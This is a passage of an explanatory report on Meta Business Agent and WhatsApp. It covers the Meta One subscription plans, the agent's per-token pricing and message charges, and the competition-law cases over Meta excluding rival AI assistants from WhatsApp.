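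The technical definitions suggest that Meta has prepared for channels beyond WhatsApp. One setting lists Messenger, Instagram, email, text messages, web chat, Line and TikTok as possible channels, but the functions for passing control of a chat and for reporting usage accept only WhatsApp. A channel's appearance in that list is weak evidence that the agent works there. 360dialog's list of limitations, which it checked in November against Meta's recent changes, still covers only WhatsApp.

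The platform therefore most likely still covered only WhatsApp in early December. Small businesses can choose from more apps for now, because the ready-made agent also works on Messenger and Instagram.

### Which models run the agent

In June, 财联社 reported that Newton-Rex of WhatsApp had said the platform used several AI models, including Muse Spark. She did not name the others in that report, and Meta has not explained which model handles which task. The agent's settings in 360dialog's copy of the definitions include no option for the model, so a business cannot choose which one its agent uses.

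Muse Spark did well on some tests at its release. It scored 89.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced scientific reasoning, while the leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI at the time scored 92 to 94 percent, according to Fortune (2026). It beat all three rivals on a difficult health benchmark, though health businesses cannot use the agent platform.

Neither test shows much about how well the model can book a car service. Meta has acknowledged a more relevant weakness, gaps in "long-horizon agentic systems", meaning AI that carries out long tasks in many steps. This would hardly matter for the garage's appointment, which needed only two tool calls, but it would matter much more for the agent that Zuckerberg described in London, which would eventually help run the whole business.

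## What do small businesses and creators get by subscribing to Meta One?

A small business that subscribes to Meta One gets more replies from the agent than it would get for free, along with a verified badge and other tools for its Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp accounts. The same plans give creators more AI-generated images and videos. Prices start at $14.99 a month for the cheapest business plan and $499 a month for the most expensive, but Meta has not published how many replies any plan includes.

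### The plans Meta launched in May

When Meta launched Meta One on 27 May 2026, none of the plans included Business Agent. The cheapest plans, released worldwide, each added features to a single app. Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus cost $3.99 a month each, and WhatsApp Plus cost $2.99. Subscribers got extras such as custom icons, story statistics and "super reactions", which The Decoder called mostly cosmetic.

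Two further plans were for heavy users of Meta AI, the company's consumer chatbot. Meta One Plus cost $7.99 a month and Meta One Premium $19.99, and Meta planned to test them from June in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia. Both raised the limits on making images and videos and on using the chatbot's slower "thinking" mode, and included the extras from the single-app plans. Premium had the same basic features as Plus but allowed more use of the AI, according to MediaPost's *Meta Eyes New Subscription Ecosystem For Social, AI, Creators, Business*. Premium's price was nearly the same as those of ChatGPT Plus and Google AI Pro, according to The Next Web's *Meta is charging for its AI chatbot for the first time*.

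Businesses and creators could choose between Essential at $14.99 and Advanced at $49.99. Meta tested the plans in Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Thailand and Bangladesh, according to BGR's *Here's What You Actually Get For Your Money*. Essential included a verified badge, protection against impersonators and more ways to display links on a profile. Advanced added tools for visibility, analytics, scheduling and sharing account access, and alerts when someone reused the subscriber's content, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Adds Paid Subscription Tiers Across Facebook, Instagram, and WhatsApp*.

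Helen Ma, Meta's head of subscriptions, told Bloomberg at the time that the company would later sell access to AI agents alongside these plans, The Next Web reported. A week later in London, Meta promised paid subscriptions for the business agent.

### The plans since September

Those subscriptions arrived on 15 September, when Meta launched Meta One more widely and included extra agent replies in the business plans. It also added two higher-priced plans, Expert and Max. The $7.99 AI plan is now called Core, though Meta still uses the old name in its help article on usage limits.

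Meta One had reached 15 million subscriptions and trials by then, according to Reuters' *Meta launches subscriptions with enhanced AI features* (2026). That figure is weak evidence of demand from businesses because it includes trials, and The News International's *Meta launches new subscription with enhanced AI features and premium tools* (2026) attributes it to the personal plans, such as Instagram Plus.

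The table combines the benefits Meta listed in late November with the starting prices given in *Meta розширює можливості підписки з орієнтацією на штучний інтелект* (Сизов, 2026). Each plan also includes the benefits of the cheaper ones.

| | Essential | Advanced | Expert | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price, from | $14.99 | $49.99 | $149 | $499 |
| Agent replies | "More" | "Even more" | "Expanded" | "Maximum" |
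| Verified badge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verified WhatsApp channels | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Reach features | Page of up to 20 links on Instagram | Chance to be featured in Facebook's feed, easier to find in search, bolder follow button, automatic follow invitations | As Advanced | As Advanced |
| Instagram posts with clickable links, per month | None listed | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Human support | None listed | 1 chat a month | 5 chats or calls a month | As often as needed |
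| Broadcast credits | None listed | 500 | 1,250 | 5,000 |

Paying does not guarantee the badge, because Meta must also verify the profile. The broadcast credits are for Business Broadcasts, a tool for sending messages to customers from the WhatsApp Business app. Meta's list does not define a credit. If one credit covers one message to one customer, a shop on the Advanced plan with 500 customers could message each of them once.

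The more expensive plans are not always better value. Expert costs about three times as much as Advanced but includes only two and a half times as many credits. Max costs ten times as much as Advanced and includes ten times as many credits, but only three times as many Instagram posts with links. Max's other benefits would mostly suit a company with a marketing team. Subscribers can share access to their Instagram account with up to 30 other people, compared with four on Advanced, and can protect up to 50 business accounts. They can also book a call with a Meta adviser about their content once every six months.

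Accounts conflict on what Essential, the cheapest plan, includes. Сизов writes that Essential and Advanced both include the bolder follow button, the automatic invitations and an improved profile, but Meta lists these only for Advanced and higher plans. Benefits can vary with location, account type and app. Meta shows them before payment, so an owner choosing Essential for one of these features can check that it is included.

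### Where Meta sells the plans, and for how much

In late November, Meta still described Meta One as "in limited testing" but also said it was becoming available worldwide through the phone apps. Meta did not list the countries. A business that cannot see the option in its app may have to wait.

Meta also excludes certain categories of profiles and Pages from all four business and creator plans, but does not name the categories. The paid benefits are not intended for governments, political organisations or politicians.

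Prices outside the United States can be much lower. In India, Essential costs ₹639 a month, Advanced ₹2,099 and the top plan ₹20,990, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta introduces ‘Meta One’ unified subscription model across apps* (2026). Each plan costs about 42 rupees for every dollar of its US price, less than half the market exchange rate.

Meta's discount in India does not cover all the personal plans. Premium, which is for consumers who make a lot of AI videos, costs ₹1,950 there, only slightly less than the Advanced plan for businesses. In dollars, Advanced costs two and a half times as much as Premium.

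The creator plans cost Dhs 46.99 to Dhs 1,199 a month in the United Arab Emirates, The News International reported. That is about $13 to $326 at the dirham's fixed exchange rate, so the top plan costs about a third less than in the United States.

### How many replies does a subscription buy?

Meta describes the agent allowances only as "more", "even more", "expanded" and "maximum" access to replies. The company declined to give exact limits for the personal Core and Premium plans, saying they could vary by country, by where in its apps someone used the AI and by system conditions, Сизов reported. Meta may have the same reason for not publishing numbers for the agent.

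Without knowing the size of the paid allowance, an owner cannot work out what a reply costs or compare the plans with another company's chatbot. A florist with 20 enquiries a day cannot tell whether Essential would cover them all or run out after a week. Meta has not published the size of the free allowance either, so the florist can only find out by using the agent until it reaches the free limit, then subscribing for a month to see how far the paid allowance goes. Subscribers can cancel at any time, which makes trying a plan less risky.

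The allowance may also depend on the app. Meta says the extra replies in Essential, Advanced and Max are for WhatsApp Business, but those in Expert are for Messenger. This is probably a drafting error, since the plans above and below Expert both offer more replies on WhatsApp. If it is accurate, a business using only WhatsApp would get no more replies for $149 than for $49.99.

None of the plans lists extra replies on Instagram, although the agent has worked there since June. A shop that sells mostly through Instagram messages should check whether its subscription covers them before paying for a larger allowance.

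### When the allowance runs out

Under Meta's published rules for the personal plans, a subscriber who reaches the AI usage limit can wait for the allowance to refresh in the next billing cycle. Unused allowance does not carry over, and subscribers cannot sell it or transfer it to another account. Profiles linked in Accounts Center, Meta's shared settings for its apps, share one allowance. After cancelling, a subscriber can use what is left until the end of the cycle.

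These rules cover image and video generation and the chatbot's thinking mode. Meta does not mention the business agent in them and has not said elsewhere what happens to a customer's message once a small business has used up its replies. The agent might pass the chat to the owner, much as the agent platform does when a larger business's budget runs out, or it might stop answering.

The difference would matter most in a busy month. If the personal rules applied to the agent and the florist's allowance ran out on 10 February, ten days before the next billing cycle, the florist would have no AI replies on Valentine's Day unless a more expensive plan restored them. Because the agent pauses the app's older away messages, some customers might not get an automatic note that the shop was busy either.

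### What creators get instead

Meta sells the same four plans to creators and businesses, but the AI benefit differs. Businesses get the agent replies, while creators get a larger monthly allowance for generating images and videos with Meta's more advanced models. The creators' allowance also rises with each higher plan, but Meta again has not published the numbers.

Subscribers can also make more use of the creator assistant on Facebook, which analyses how a creator's content performs, who watches it and how it earns money. Eligible creators can start using the assistant for free. It advises the creator and, unlike the business agent, does not answer followers.

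Many of the remaining benefits suit people who publish regularly:

- Essential includes 3 terabytes of storage for projects in Edits, Meta's video-editing app, and Max includes 30.
- From Advanced upwards, creators can schedule Instagram posts and reels up to a year ahead and stories up to 30 days ahead.
- Advanced subscribers can act up to twice a month when others use their Facebook content, and can request a credit label for their original Instagram reels just as often.
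- Subscribers can compare their results on Instagram with those of up to 10 competitors, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches Meta One for Business add-on packages*.

Links may be the most valuable of these tools for a creator who sells something. Instagram does not normally make web addresses in captions clickable, so followers have to go to the creator's profile to find a link. An Advanced subscriber can put clickable links in four posts and four reels a month, so someone who posts every day would have to choose which ones get a link.

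A creator who also runs a business account can probably use the agent. A yoga teacher who sells classes through the WhatsApp Business app counts as a business there, and none of the published requirements excludes someone for also being a creator. But Meta does not list agent replies among the benefits for creators, so a subscription may not include them for a creator who has only an Instagram account.

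A creator who only wants to make more images could consider Core, a personal plan. It starts at $7.99, about half the price of Essential, but lacks the badge and the professional tools. Meta says Facebook Pages and Instagram business accounts cannot subscribe to Core, so the creator would need a personal account. Meta does not disclose how much AI use each plan allows, so the creator cannot know whether Essential includes more than Core or the same amount.

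### How the business plans differ from the consumer plans

Meta sells AI to small businesses much as it does to consumers. Basic use is free, and a monthly fee buys a larger allowance. TechRepublic compared the May plans to cloud computing, where light use may be free but suppliers charge by usage for heavier workloads.

A consumer on Premium can stop making videos when the allowance is low, but the florist can't control how many replies the business agent sends, because that depends on how many customers write and how many questions they ask. A successful advertisement could use up the month's allowance in a weekend, and the florist would then have to answer the remaining customers personally or pay more.

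A subscription protects the business from an unexpected bill. A busy weekend costs a larger business more if it pays by the token, but the florist's fee stays at $14.99 unless the florist chooses a more expensive plan. For a small shop, a predictable fee may well be worth more than knowing the exact price of each reply.

### The complaint about paid support and visibility

The Next Web criticised Meta for putting human support in the $49.99 plan. Small businesses had long complained that it was nearly impossible to reach a person at Meta when something went wrong with their pages, and now they had to pay to do it. The September plans strengthen that criticism because an Advanced subscriber gets one chat with support staff a month. A business that uses its chat to regain access to its account may have to wait or upgrade if it has a second problem that month.

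Meta already charged businesses for support before Meta One, however, through several plans under the name Meta Verified. In the Philippines, even the cheapest, at 469 pesos a month, included chat or email with support staff, according to YugaTech's *Meta Verified for business priced in the Philippines*. Essential, the cheapest business plan in Meta One, lists no human support. Losing that support is the bigger change for a small business choosing between the two entry plans.

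BGR described Advanced as giving subscribers priority in the algorithm that chooses what people see. Meta promises only an "opportunity" to be featured in Facebook's feed and a profile that is easier to find in search. It does not promise a number of extra views, and subscribers may have trouble telling whether the plan made them more visible.

Even so, the benefit to subscribers could harm other businesses. A feed has limited space, so if a bakery appears more often because it pays, another business must appear less often. Businesses can already buy attention on Facebook through advertising, but Meta labels advertisements as sponsored. It does not mention a similar label for featured posts in its description of the subscription.

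Meta also promotes automatic follow invitations as a way to "grow followers automatically", but Social Media Today noted that there was little data showing that they work. Even if they do, a follower who lives too far away to buy anything is worth little to a local shop.

Meta promotes the plans mainly as convenient. According to Hutchinson, the company told businesses that Meta One puts AI, business tools and audience information in one place, inside the apps their customers already use. Meta also says the core functions of its apps and basic use of Meta AI will remain free, according to Reuters. It says it will keep adding features to help small businesses with marketing and operations.

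Convenience is a reasonable argument for charging for the agent, since each reply uses Meta's computing power and the owner can try the agent before paying. It is a less persuasive argument for charging for support, because a business that has lost access to its page needs help getting back a service it was already using, and only Meta can provide that help.

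## What does the agent cost a larger business?

A larger business that uses the agent platform pays Meta about 4 to 5 US cents for each reply the agent sends. The rate is the same worldwide, and Meta gives no free replies. The business also pays for messages from its staff, at prices that depend on the customer's country.

Meta introduced these charges in stages:

- **1 July 2026:** Meta opened the platform and charged nothing for the agent's replies.
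- **1 August:** Meta began charging for the replies by the token.
- **8 September:** Meta began accepting Visa and Mastercard, so businesses no longer needed a credit line.
- **1 October:** Meta began charging for service messages (free-form replies from staff or another company's AI) and for utility templates sent within the customer service window.

The October charges ended a free period that had begun in November 2024 for service messages and in July 2025 for utility templates. Wati, a solution provider, points out that the new charges apply only to the WhatsApp Business Platform, so a shop that uses only the phone app doesn't pay them. Business Today's *WhatsApp introduces token based pricing for AI Agents from August 1* (2026) describes the people who would pay for the agent by the token more broadly, as "WhatsApp Business users", which could have alarmed small shops.

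### The price of a reply

Meta charges $2.00 per million tokens, so the cost in dollars is:

cost = billed tokens × $2.00 / 1,000,000

A typical reply uses 20,000 to 25,000 tokens, according to Meta, so it costs 4 to 5 cents. That price covers both the AI's work and the delivery of the message. Meta does not add its charge for marketing messages, even if the reply promotes a product.

Meta gives two examples. In the first, a customer asks when a business opens, and the agent sends four messages using about 80,000 tokens, which cost 16 cents by the formula. In the second, a customer needs help assembling a product, and the agent sends ten messages using about 250,000 tokens, which cost 50 cents. Meta gives ranges of 16 to 20 cents and 40 to 50 cents, apparently because it multiplied the number of messages by 4 to 5 cents.

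The assembly chat costs about three times as much as the simpler one, mainly because it has more messages. Each message uses only about 25 percent more tokens. A business may therefore save the most by getting the agent to resolve questions in fewer messages. If the agent gave the opening hours in a single message, the answer would cost about 4 cents.

Meta gives volume discounts on utility and authentication templates but not on the agent. A chain whose agent sends 100,000 replies a month would pay $4,000 to $5,000. It could cap spending at $500 per 30 days by setting the agent's budget at 250 million tokens, enough for 10,000 to 12,500 typical replies.

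The business can also check whether its own replies match Meta's estimate. Meta reports billed messages, tokens and cost by hour, day or month, according to 360dialog's copy of the technical definitions. Jelou tells its clients that no usage breakdown is available yet, but it may have written this before Meta added the reports.

### Why does a short answer use so many tokens?

A hundred tokens are about 75 English words, according to *Token management for agents*, a guide from Retool, which makes tools for building business software. At that rate, 20,000 tokens are about 15,000 words, and a four-word sentence such as "We open at nine" is about five tokens.

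Most of the tokens come from text such as the agent's instructions, the earlier chat and results from the business's software. Retool says the user's own message is often only 1 to 2 percent of the tokens an agent processes. That figure is for agents in general, but in Meta's agent a single skill of the maximum length adds roughly 5,000 tokens.

The model may also process the same text several times, because one reply can take several calls to the model. When a customer wants an appointment, the first call might request a search for free times, and a later call might process the conversation again with the results to produce the answer. Three calls of 7,000 tokens each would use 21,000 tokens. Meta has not published a breakdown of a typical reply, so this is only a likely explanation.

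Other companies also use the amount of input to measure an agent's work. In one version of its product, Elastic, which makes search software, charges for each completed exchange with an agent and adds an extra charge when the exchange uses many input tokens.

Meta bills for input and output tokens but not for cache tokens, which represent text the system has already processed and stored for reuse. Instructions that stay the same from one reply to the next are well suited to caching. Meta's estimate of 20,000 to 25,000 tokens seems to exclude cached text already, because Meta multiplies the estimate directly by the price.

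Meta also charges only for delivered messages that the business sends. There is no message charge for a customer's question, but its tokens count as input when the agent reads it.

Shorter instructions could reduce the bill. If a business cut 2,000 billed tokens of instructions per reply, it would save 0.4 cents each time, or $400 over 100,000 replies. It would save less if Meta was already caching some of that text.

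### The shopping chat before and after October

In Meta's example of the abandoned basket, a shop sends five messages. Meta would have charged for one of them in July, three in August or September, and all five from October.

Some charges are much larger than others. Gupshup's *October 2026* (2026), an update from another solution provider, lists Meta's message rates for several countries. The table shows the example's charges in US cents, using the rates for customers in Morocco.

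| Message | July | August and September | From 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket reminder (marketing template) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.14 |
| Agent's answer about size | 0 | 4–5 | 4–5 |
| Agent's answer about colour | 0 | 4–5 | 4–5 |
| Employee's reply (service message) | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Order confirmation (utility template) | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |
| **Total** | **2.25** | **10.25–12.25** | **16.74–18.74** |

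The agent's two answers make up about half of the October total. The employee's reply and the order confirmation add 4.6 cents, and the reminder also costs more because Meta gave Morocco its own, higher rates on 1 October.

Meta's count of five charges assumes that the shop has used up its free service messages for the month. If it hasn't, the employee's reply is free and the Moroccan total falls to between 14.44 and 16.44 cents.

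### The 1,000 free service messages

Each business phone number gets 1,000 free service messages a month, and unused ones do not carry over. The allowance covers replies from staff and from other companies' AI, but not from Meta's agent.

Meta seems to have added this allowance after announcing the October charges. Gupshup marks it as new in September, and Wati, in a guide based on information from July, warns that every free-text reply would cost money. By 30 September, Neerman (2026) was telling shops in *WhatsApp customer service will become a paid service for online stores* that they would pay for ordinary replies only after using up a monthly free quota.

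The value of the allowance depends on the customer's country, because Meta charges for service messages at that country's utility template rate. Without the allowance, a thousand messages would cost $2 in Sri Lanka, $6.80 in Brazil and $44 in Kuwait.

Large businesses will use up the message allowance quickly. Wati gives the example of a company with 5,000 support chats a month and five or six replies in each, which adds up to 25,000 to 30,000 messages. If they all came from one phone number, the allowance would cover no more than 4 percent of them. In Brazil, Meta would charge about $163 to $197 to deliver the rest.

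Meta's agent would cost $1,000 to $1,500 for the same number of replies, or 20 to 30 cents a chat, but the company would not have to pay staff to write the replies. At a wage of $6 an hour, 20 to 30 cents covers two to three minutes of an employee's time, so the agent could pay for itself if it saved more time than that on each chat. It would save less if staff had to finish many of the chats.

The business still needs a payment method to send more than the 1,000 free messages. On 28 September, Meta warned that it would stop delivering service messages on 1 October for businesses without a payment method. On its pricing page, updated two days later, Meta says it will stop only after those businesses have used their free messages.

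Eligible governments and non-profit organisations get unlimited free service messages until the end of 2027. This does not cover Meta's agent, so a charity would pay the full token price for the agent's replies but nothing to deliver replies from its volunteers.

### Replies after a click on an advertisement

Other messages can be free when a customer writes to a business from a click-to-message ad using the phone app. If the business replies within 24 hours with a template or service message, that reply is free and starts what Meta calls the free entry point window, during which further templates and service messages are also free. The window used to last 72 hours. It can now last up to seven days, and Gupshup says the length varies by business.

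Meta still charges for the agent's replies during this period, explaining that delivery is free but the business must pay for the tokens. However, it charges the usual $2.00 per million tokens, a rate that includes delivery, and gives no discount. If the shopping chat had started with an ad, the shop would have paid only for the agent's two answers, at 8 to 10 cents.

Suppose 200 people message a business after clicking on its ad, and each gets five replies. Meta would charge the business only for the ad if staff sent all the replies, but another $40 to $50 if the agent sent them.

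The agent's replies may also fail to start the free period. Meta says marketing, utility, authentication and service messages start it, but doesn't list the agent's messages. If the list is complete and only the agent answers a customer who came from an ad, the business would still pay the normal rate for a marketing template sent two days later. Advertisers that rely on such follow-ups can check their first bills for these charges.

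### Does Meta's comparison for Brazil hold up?

In its notice about the price changes, Meta compared the cost of its agent with that of other companies' AI for 1,000 replies to customers in Brazil. The last column shows the totals recalculated for a business that sends only those 1,000 replies in a month, all from one phone number, and so pays nothing to deliver the outside AI's messages.

| Who writes the replies | AI cost | Delivery | Meta's total | Total with free service messages |
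|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple outside AI | $20 | $6.80 | About $27 | $20 |
| Advanced outside AI | $90 | $6.80 | About $97 | $90 |
| Meta's agent | $40–50 | Included | $40–50 | $40–50 |

Meta's arithmetic is right, and the free messages do not change how the three options rank by cost. The simple AI is the cheapest and costs at most half as much as Meta's agent, while the advanced AI is the most expensive. The free messages make even less difference for a phone number that handles many messages. For 10,000 replies, they reduce the cost of the simple AI from $268 to about $261 and the cost of the advanced AI from $968 to about $961.

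On its main pricing page, Meta compares the cost of 10,000 replies from an outside AI, about $968, with the cost from its own agent, $400 to $500. It leaves out the simple AI, a cheaper option that it includes in its estimates elsewhere. Meta also does not deduct the free messages from these figures, although it describes them on the same page.

Meta has a case for comparing its agent with the advanced AI, because it classes both as "higher-complexity". A business that wants an AI to look up orders and make bookings may need that complexity. But if most of a business's customers ask about opening hours, the simple AI might answer them for much less. The business can't switch Meta's agent to a cheaper model for those questions.

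The prices for outside AI are also rough. Meta says it used public information and benchmarks, but does not name the products. If the advanced AI used 25,000 tokens for each reply, as Meta's agent does in the comparison, its cost of 9 cents would mean $3.60 per million tokens. At that price, a reply that used only 5,000 tokens would cost 1.8 cents. Once a business in Brazil has used up its free messages, an outside AI is cheaper than Meta's agent if it costs less than about 3.3 cents a reply, and more expensive if it costs over 4.3 cents.

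Wati repeats Meta's figure of about $268 for 10,000 replies but applies it to human staff as well as simple bots. The figure includes $200 for AI, which staff don't need, and leaves out their wages. For replies written by staff, Meta would charge $68 for delivery, before deducting the free messages.

Delivery is also fairly cheap in Brazil. Meta's agent costs the same everywhere, so the comparison changes where delivery costs more. If outside AI costs the same in Kuwait and Sri Lanka as in Brazil, 1,000 replies from the simple AI after the free messages run out cost $64 in Kuwait, which is more than Meta's agent, and $22 in Sri Lanka. Kuwait's delivery charge alone is 4.4 cents, about as much as Meta charges for a complete reply from its agent.

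### How do token prices compare with a subscription?

Meta has not published how many replies its Meta One plans include. At the agent platform's token price, a reply costs 4 to 5 cents, so the Essential plan's starting price of $14.99 would buy about 300 to 375 replies there, and the Advanced plan's $49.99 would buy about 1,000 to 1,250.

Readers cannot calculate the allowances from these numbers, because Meta may charge small businesses less for each reply and the subscriptions also pay for the verified badge and other tools.

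But they do suggest that a small shop could need more replies than its fee would buy at the platform's price. If a florist gets 20 enquiries a day and the agent sends four replies to each, it sends 2,400 replies in 30 days. These would cost $96 to $120 on the platform. If Essential covered them all, the florist would pay less than a sixth of the platform's price for each.

### Who sends the bill?

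Meta bills the business directly for the agent, even if the business reaches WhatsApp through a solution provider. A Solution Partner normally invoices its clients for their messages, so these clients now receive a separate bill from Meta for the agent.

360dialog's *Who Bills You for Meta Business Agent Messages* explains that the provider cannot add a markup to the token charge because it never handles the payment. It can still charge for its own services. 360dialog charges a subscription for access and support, while Jelou says it adds no fee for the agent. A business comparing the agent with an outside chatbot should therefore include any provider fees it would have to pay in either case.

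Meta sends a monthly invoice to businesses that have a credit line. Once a business has added the agent to its credit line, it cannot pay for the agent by card. Businesses without a credit line can apply for one or pay by card.

Meta supports 16 currencies, but it sets the token price only in dollars. For businesses that pay in another currency, it converts the price at the exchange rate on the day it delivers each message. Their costs can therefore rise even if Meta doesn't change the dollar price. The cost of service messages is more predictable because Meta publishes fixed rates for them in each currency.

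Businesses in India must pay for the agent in rupees. Those in Brazil pay in reais if they use a card and in dollars if Meta invoices them.

### Has Meta changed the price since?

In late November, Meta still listed a price of $2.00 per million tokens and had announced no change. Under its published calendar, Meta can change prices only on the first day of a quarter. It promises at least one month's notice of new rates, three months' notice of an addition such as a new volume discount, and six months' notice of a change in how it charges. It therefore had until 1 December to announce new rates for 1 January 2027.

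A business that uses the agent cannot be sure that Meta will follow the calendar the next time it changes its charges. Meta announced the token charges on 1 July and introduced them on 1 August, which is not the first day of a quarter, though it may have treated them as part of the launch of a new product.

Indian businesses must move their WhatsApp messaging accounts to rupees by 31 December 2026, because Meta will stop delivering messages from those still in other currencies the next day. Brazilian businesses have until 30 June 2027 to move theirs to reais.

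## Does Meta favour its own agent over rival AI on WhatsApp?

Meta shut ChatGPT and other general-purpose AI assistants out of WhatsApp on 15 January 2026, leaving its own chatbot, Meta AI, as the only one there. Under pressure from competition authorities, it has since let them back in for users in 32 countries. It never banned the outside chatbots that businesses use to answer customers, which compete directly with Meta Business Agent. Since October, however, businesses have had to pay Meta to deliver those chatbots' replies beyond a free monthly allowance.

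### Which AI did Meta ban?

Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) defines the affected companies, which it calls AI Providers, as developers of large language models, general-purpose assistants and similar technologies who provide certain services on the Platform. Since 15 January, they may offer general-purpose assistants there only where the law requires Meta to permit it.

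Meta's ban covers services whose main product is AI, but not AI that supports another service, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. For example, Meta restricts ChatGPT but allows a florist's chatbot that helps customers buy flowers, even if both run on the same OpenAI model.

A solution provider that builds chatbots for shops could easily fit Meta's description of an AI developer, so the rule must depend on what a bot does. Some bots could be hard to classify, such as a bank's chatbot that also plans holidays and writes letters. Meta has to classify every bot as an assistant or not, because it bills assistants' messages in a separate category.

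The distinction also limits what a business can learn about Meta's agent from the competition cases. Authorities in Italy, the European Union, Brazil and Türkiye acted to protect rivals of Meta AI, a consumer chatbot, and all four cases began before Meta launched Meta Business Agent in June.

### Italy and the European Union

The Italian Competition Authority acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp when Meta announced the new terms on 15 October 2025. It then widened the investigation and imposed interim measures (temporary orders that apply while an investigation continues), according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*.

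The authority named ChatGPT, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and the smaller assistant Luzia as affected services, according to PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout*. In December, before the ban took effect, it ordered Meta to suspend the restrictions for Italy's 37 million WhatsApp users. Meta allowed assistants to serve Italian users, but from 16 February it charged for every reply they sent.

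The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025. GDN Online reported that the complainants included the developer of the Poke.com assistant, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival. The case covered the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) but at first excluded Italy.

On 9 February 2026 the Commission sent Meta a Statement of Objections, which formally set out its preliminary case. Meta replied on 2 March and announced two days later that assistants could return for a fee. According to the European Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* (2026), the fee seemed to exclude rivals just as the ban had. The Commission also extended its case to Italy, working with the Italian authority.

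Meta then offered free access for one month in May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. On 9 June the Commission extended free access for the time being by ordering Meta to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025.

The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) gives three grounds for the order:

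- Meta has been dominant in consumer messaging in the EEA since at least January 2023.
- It abused that position by refusing rivals access to a system it had developed for outside companies and previously opened to them, and then by charging a fee equivalent to the ban.
- Waiting for a final decision could do lasting damage to competition while the market for AI assistants is still forming.

For interim measures, the Commission had to establish the first two only "at first sight". Its main investigation may still clear Meta.

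Meta had five working days to comply. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, told reporters that Meta must keep access free until the final decision or until June 2029 at the latest (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its annual turnover and add daily penalties.

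The Commission had used this power only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. It did not use the Digital Markets Act, the EU's newer law for very large platforms, because none of the law's duties fitted the case, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*. The Act requires Meta to open WhatsApp to rival messaging services, but an AI assistant is not one.

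Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. In *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*, Ferrari and Hirst (2026) expect the appeal to test the Commission's rare use of interim measures. Meta has some reason for hope, since a court suspended an earlier interim order against the data company IMS Health. But an appeal does not automatically suspend an order, and in mid-October Meta still listed free access throughout the EEA.

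### Brazil

The makers of Luzia and another assistant, Zapia, complained to Brazil's competition authority, the Administrative Council for Economic Defense (CADE), on 21 November 2025. CADE's investigators ordered Meta to suspend the new terms on 12 January 2026, three days before they were due to take effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction*.

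Meta won a court injunction against CADE's order, but a federal judge later revoked the injunction. The judge thought suspending the order could harm competition and consumers more than keeping it. According to CADE, the judge also found concrete evidence that Meta's ban on rival AI would give Meta AI an artificial monopoly inside WhatsApp.

CADE's tribunal upheld the order on 4 March (Baumert, 2026, *CADE Tribunal preserves AI providers' access to WhatsApp Business API*). The vote was unanimous, and the tribunal gave Meta five days to comply, according to CADE's published minutes. Meta announced paid access in Europe the same day and chose the same solution for Brazil. From 11 March it would charge AI providers 6.25 US cents for each free-form message.

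CADE did not accept this either. In April the tribunal upheld a fine on Meta for failing to comply with the order, and said its decision would let AI chatbots operate without additional charges (CADE, 2026). A daily fine was to continue until Meta proved it had fully complied (CADE, *Ata de Sessão de Julgamento*, 2026).

Yet in October, six months after that decision, Meta's pricing page still listed a charge for Brazil. Meta may be paying the daily fine while it contests the decision, or a later ruling may have allowed the charge. Either way, an AI company planning to serve Brazilians on WhatsApp should budget for the charge.

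### Türkiye

The Turkish Competition Board decided on 14 May to investigate Meta and impose an interim measure, and announced both on 5 June. The investigation covers Meta's integration of Meta AI into WhatsApp and its exclusion of other assistants. The interim measure requires Meta to let rival assistants operate on terms that do not make this difficult in practice or "economically", according to the Turkish Competition Authority's *It was Decided to Initiate an Investigation and Impose an Interim Measure* (2026).

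The last word is probably there because Meta had, by May, responded to orders or charges in Italy, the EU and Brazil by introducing a fee. The Turkish wording leaves little room for one. Meta had a month to comply after receiving the Board's full reasoning, and it opened WhatsApp to assistants in Türkiye on 15 October without a fee.

### Where assistants can operate now

Meta's terms depend on the country code of the user's phone number, so an American company can serve German users for free.

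| User's country | Past charges | Terms since 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 16 February to 12 May 2026 | Allowed, free |
| 29 other EEA countries | 11 March to 12 May 2026 | Allowed, free |
| Brazil | From 11 March 2026 | Allowed, with a charge for each message |
| Türkiye | None | Allowed, free |
| All others, including the United States, the United Kingdom and India | None | Not allowed |

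Meta has thus opened WhatsApp to rival assistants only where an authority has intervened, and its terms commit it to nothing more.

### How good is Meta's defence?

In December 2025 Meta justified the ban by telling CADE that general-purpose chatbots were causing infrastructure problems that the WhatsApp Business Platform was not designed to handle, according to PPC Land's *Brazil blocks Meta's WhatsApp AI chatbot ban in surprise move*. This is plausible, because a person can easily exchange more messages with an assistant in an evening than with an airline in a year.

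But a company with an overloaded system can limit traffic or charge for it without excluding one type of customer. In CADE's view, Meta first welcomed outside AI companies, then gave its own assistant preferential access, and finally excluded the others. The Commission also rejected the technical argument, along with Meta's claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that the fee had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

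The argument that rivals don't need WhatsApp has some merit for ChatGPT, which has its own app and website and was in use long before people could message it on WhatsApp. The argument is weaker for a small company such as the maker of Luzia or Poke, which would have to persuade people to install another app. Ribera specifically mentioned these smaller assistants and the roughly 6,700 AI start-ups in Europe.

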